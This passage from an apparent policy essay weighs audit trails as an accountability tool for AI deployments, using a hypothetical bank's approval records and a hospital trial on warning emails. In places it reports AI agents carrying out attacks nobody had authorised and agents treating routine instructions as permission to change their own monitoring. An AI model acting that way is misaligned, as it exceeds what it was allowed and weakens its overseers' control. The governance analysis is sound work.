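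Publicity has some value as a consequence. OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to conduct a review that no regulator had ordered, and the review uncovered incidents that two of the victims had missed. But this depended on both companies acting voluntarily, and a legal duty would matter most for a company that preferred not to publish or investigate.

### Sequence and cause

One objection to relying on records is that they show the order of events but not the cause. Anthropic had far more detailed records than the bank would, and still could not trace Claude Mythos 5's biased reasoning to a single root cause in its training.

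However, a detailed record allows some experiments. Anthropic's researchers restarted models from chosen points in the transcripts, sometimes after changing the evidence the models saw. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised an attack, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. This is decent evidence that the missing information about authorisation had contributed to the original behaviour.

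An internal research model stopped its attack once it concluded that the target was real, but it continued in most reruns. The good outcome in the original transcript may therefore have been luck.

Nobody can rerun employee-102's decision with a different request on the screen. To explain a person's decision, an investigator has to rely on interviews, emails and comparison with similar decisions. But accountability often doesn't require proof of cause. The bank can hold somebody responsible for raising the share of customers without approval, whether or not any customer lost money.

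### Routine approvals

Another objection is that approvals can become as routine as the reasons hospital staff gave for unusual access. A complete set of approvals might then protect the organisation from blame even though nobody had examined the requests.

An auditor can look in the trail for signs that an approver used judgement. Employee-102 took two days over DR-2041, halved the number of GPUs and gave a reason, which suggests some judgement. If the same person had approved 300 requests in a month, each within ten seconds and without changes, the auditor should give those approvals very little weight. Time alone is a poor measure, since a request can sit unread for two days before somebody approves it. A better test would be to occasionally submit a deliberately flawed request, such as one with no end date, and see whether the approver notices.

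OpenAI's October cases point to a related problem with broad permissions. If an agent can take a routine instruction as permission to change its own monitoring, the approval needs to state the limits and the platform needs to enforce them. Adding more approval screens would not help if they all used the same vague wording.

### Blame for the junior requester

Trails tend to be most detailed about the people with the least power. CH-12 records employee-417's identity, the exact change and the time to the minute, but nothing about the manager who let teams change traffic settings without an approval check, or the executive who chose to reconcile the records in April instead of every night. They probably made those decisions months earlier, in meetings that no software logged. An investigator who followed only the log would identify employee-417 and might stop there.

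The usual reply is to record policies the same way as requests, with an owner, a date and a reason for each rule. If the bank knowingly ran the pilot without a check on traffic changes, somebody should have signed a waiver. Ojewale and colleagues' design has an event type for such waivers. This is sound but incomplete, because senior staff usually decide what the organisation records and have a reason to leave out their own choices. An outside investigator should therefore be able to ask who set a policy even if the trail has no entry for it.

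Some organisations avoid blaming individuals. Anthropic's July report refers to a "blameless postmortem culture", in which reviewers look for faults in a process rather than a culprit. The report names Irregular but no employee of either company, and Anthropic writes that it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. Avoiding individual blame probably makes staff more willing to admit mistakes. But unless the organisation faces consequences instead, the review ends with a list of improvements that no outsider can enforce.

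The Australian government is considering a "failure to prevent" offence, which could make the company liable. Australia already has one for foreign bribery, and a company has a defence if it proves it had adequate procedures. If an AI offence took the same form, a deployment trail would be useful evidence of those procedures. But the offence could also encourage companies to produce paperwork for the defence, and approvals would again become routine.

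### Do audit logs change behaviour?

Hospitals offer better measurements than the AI industry does. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* was a controlled trial of 444 American hospital employees whom a monitoring system had flagged for opening records without permission. The hospital emailed a warning to 219 of them and sent nothing to the other 225. Four of the warned employees (about 2%) opened records without permission again, compared with 90 of the others (40%).

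The hospital logged both groups, so the trial measured the effect of acting on logs rather than just keeping them. The 40% figure suggests that logging alone did little to restrain people who had already broken the rules, perhaps because they saw no sign that anyone read the logs. This is a reason for the bank to message employee-417 promptly rather than wait for an audit in April.

The effect might be smaller for deployments. The trial covered one hospital and only employees whom the system had already caught. An employee who looks up a patient's record out of curiosity acts alone and has no business justification, whereas a team that expands a successful pilot may have its manager's support. A warning email to the requester would have little effect if the manager had asked for the change.

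The incidents of 2026 offer only weak evidence on whether records shorten investigations. Anthropic found three incidents within a day of starting to look, which would have been impossible without transcripts. But there is no comparison group, and the quick search missed a fourth incident. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took longer to notify the agency than some investigations take to complete.

Almost no research tests deployment-request trails directly, and no published study appears to compare teams that keep such a trail with teams that do not. A large bank could run such a study fairly cheaply. It could introduce the trail in a randomly chosen half of its teams and count unapproved changes in both halves, using traffic settings and GPU records that the teams do not control. It could then ask auditors the same questions about deployments in each half and measure how long they took to find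 out who had approved what and how often they were wrong.
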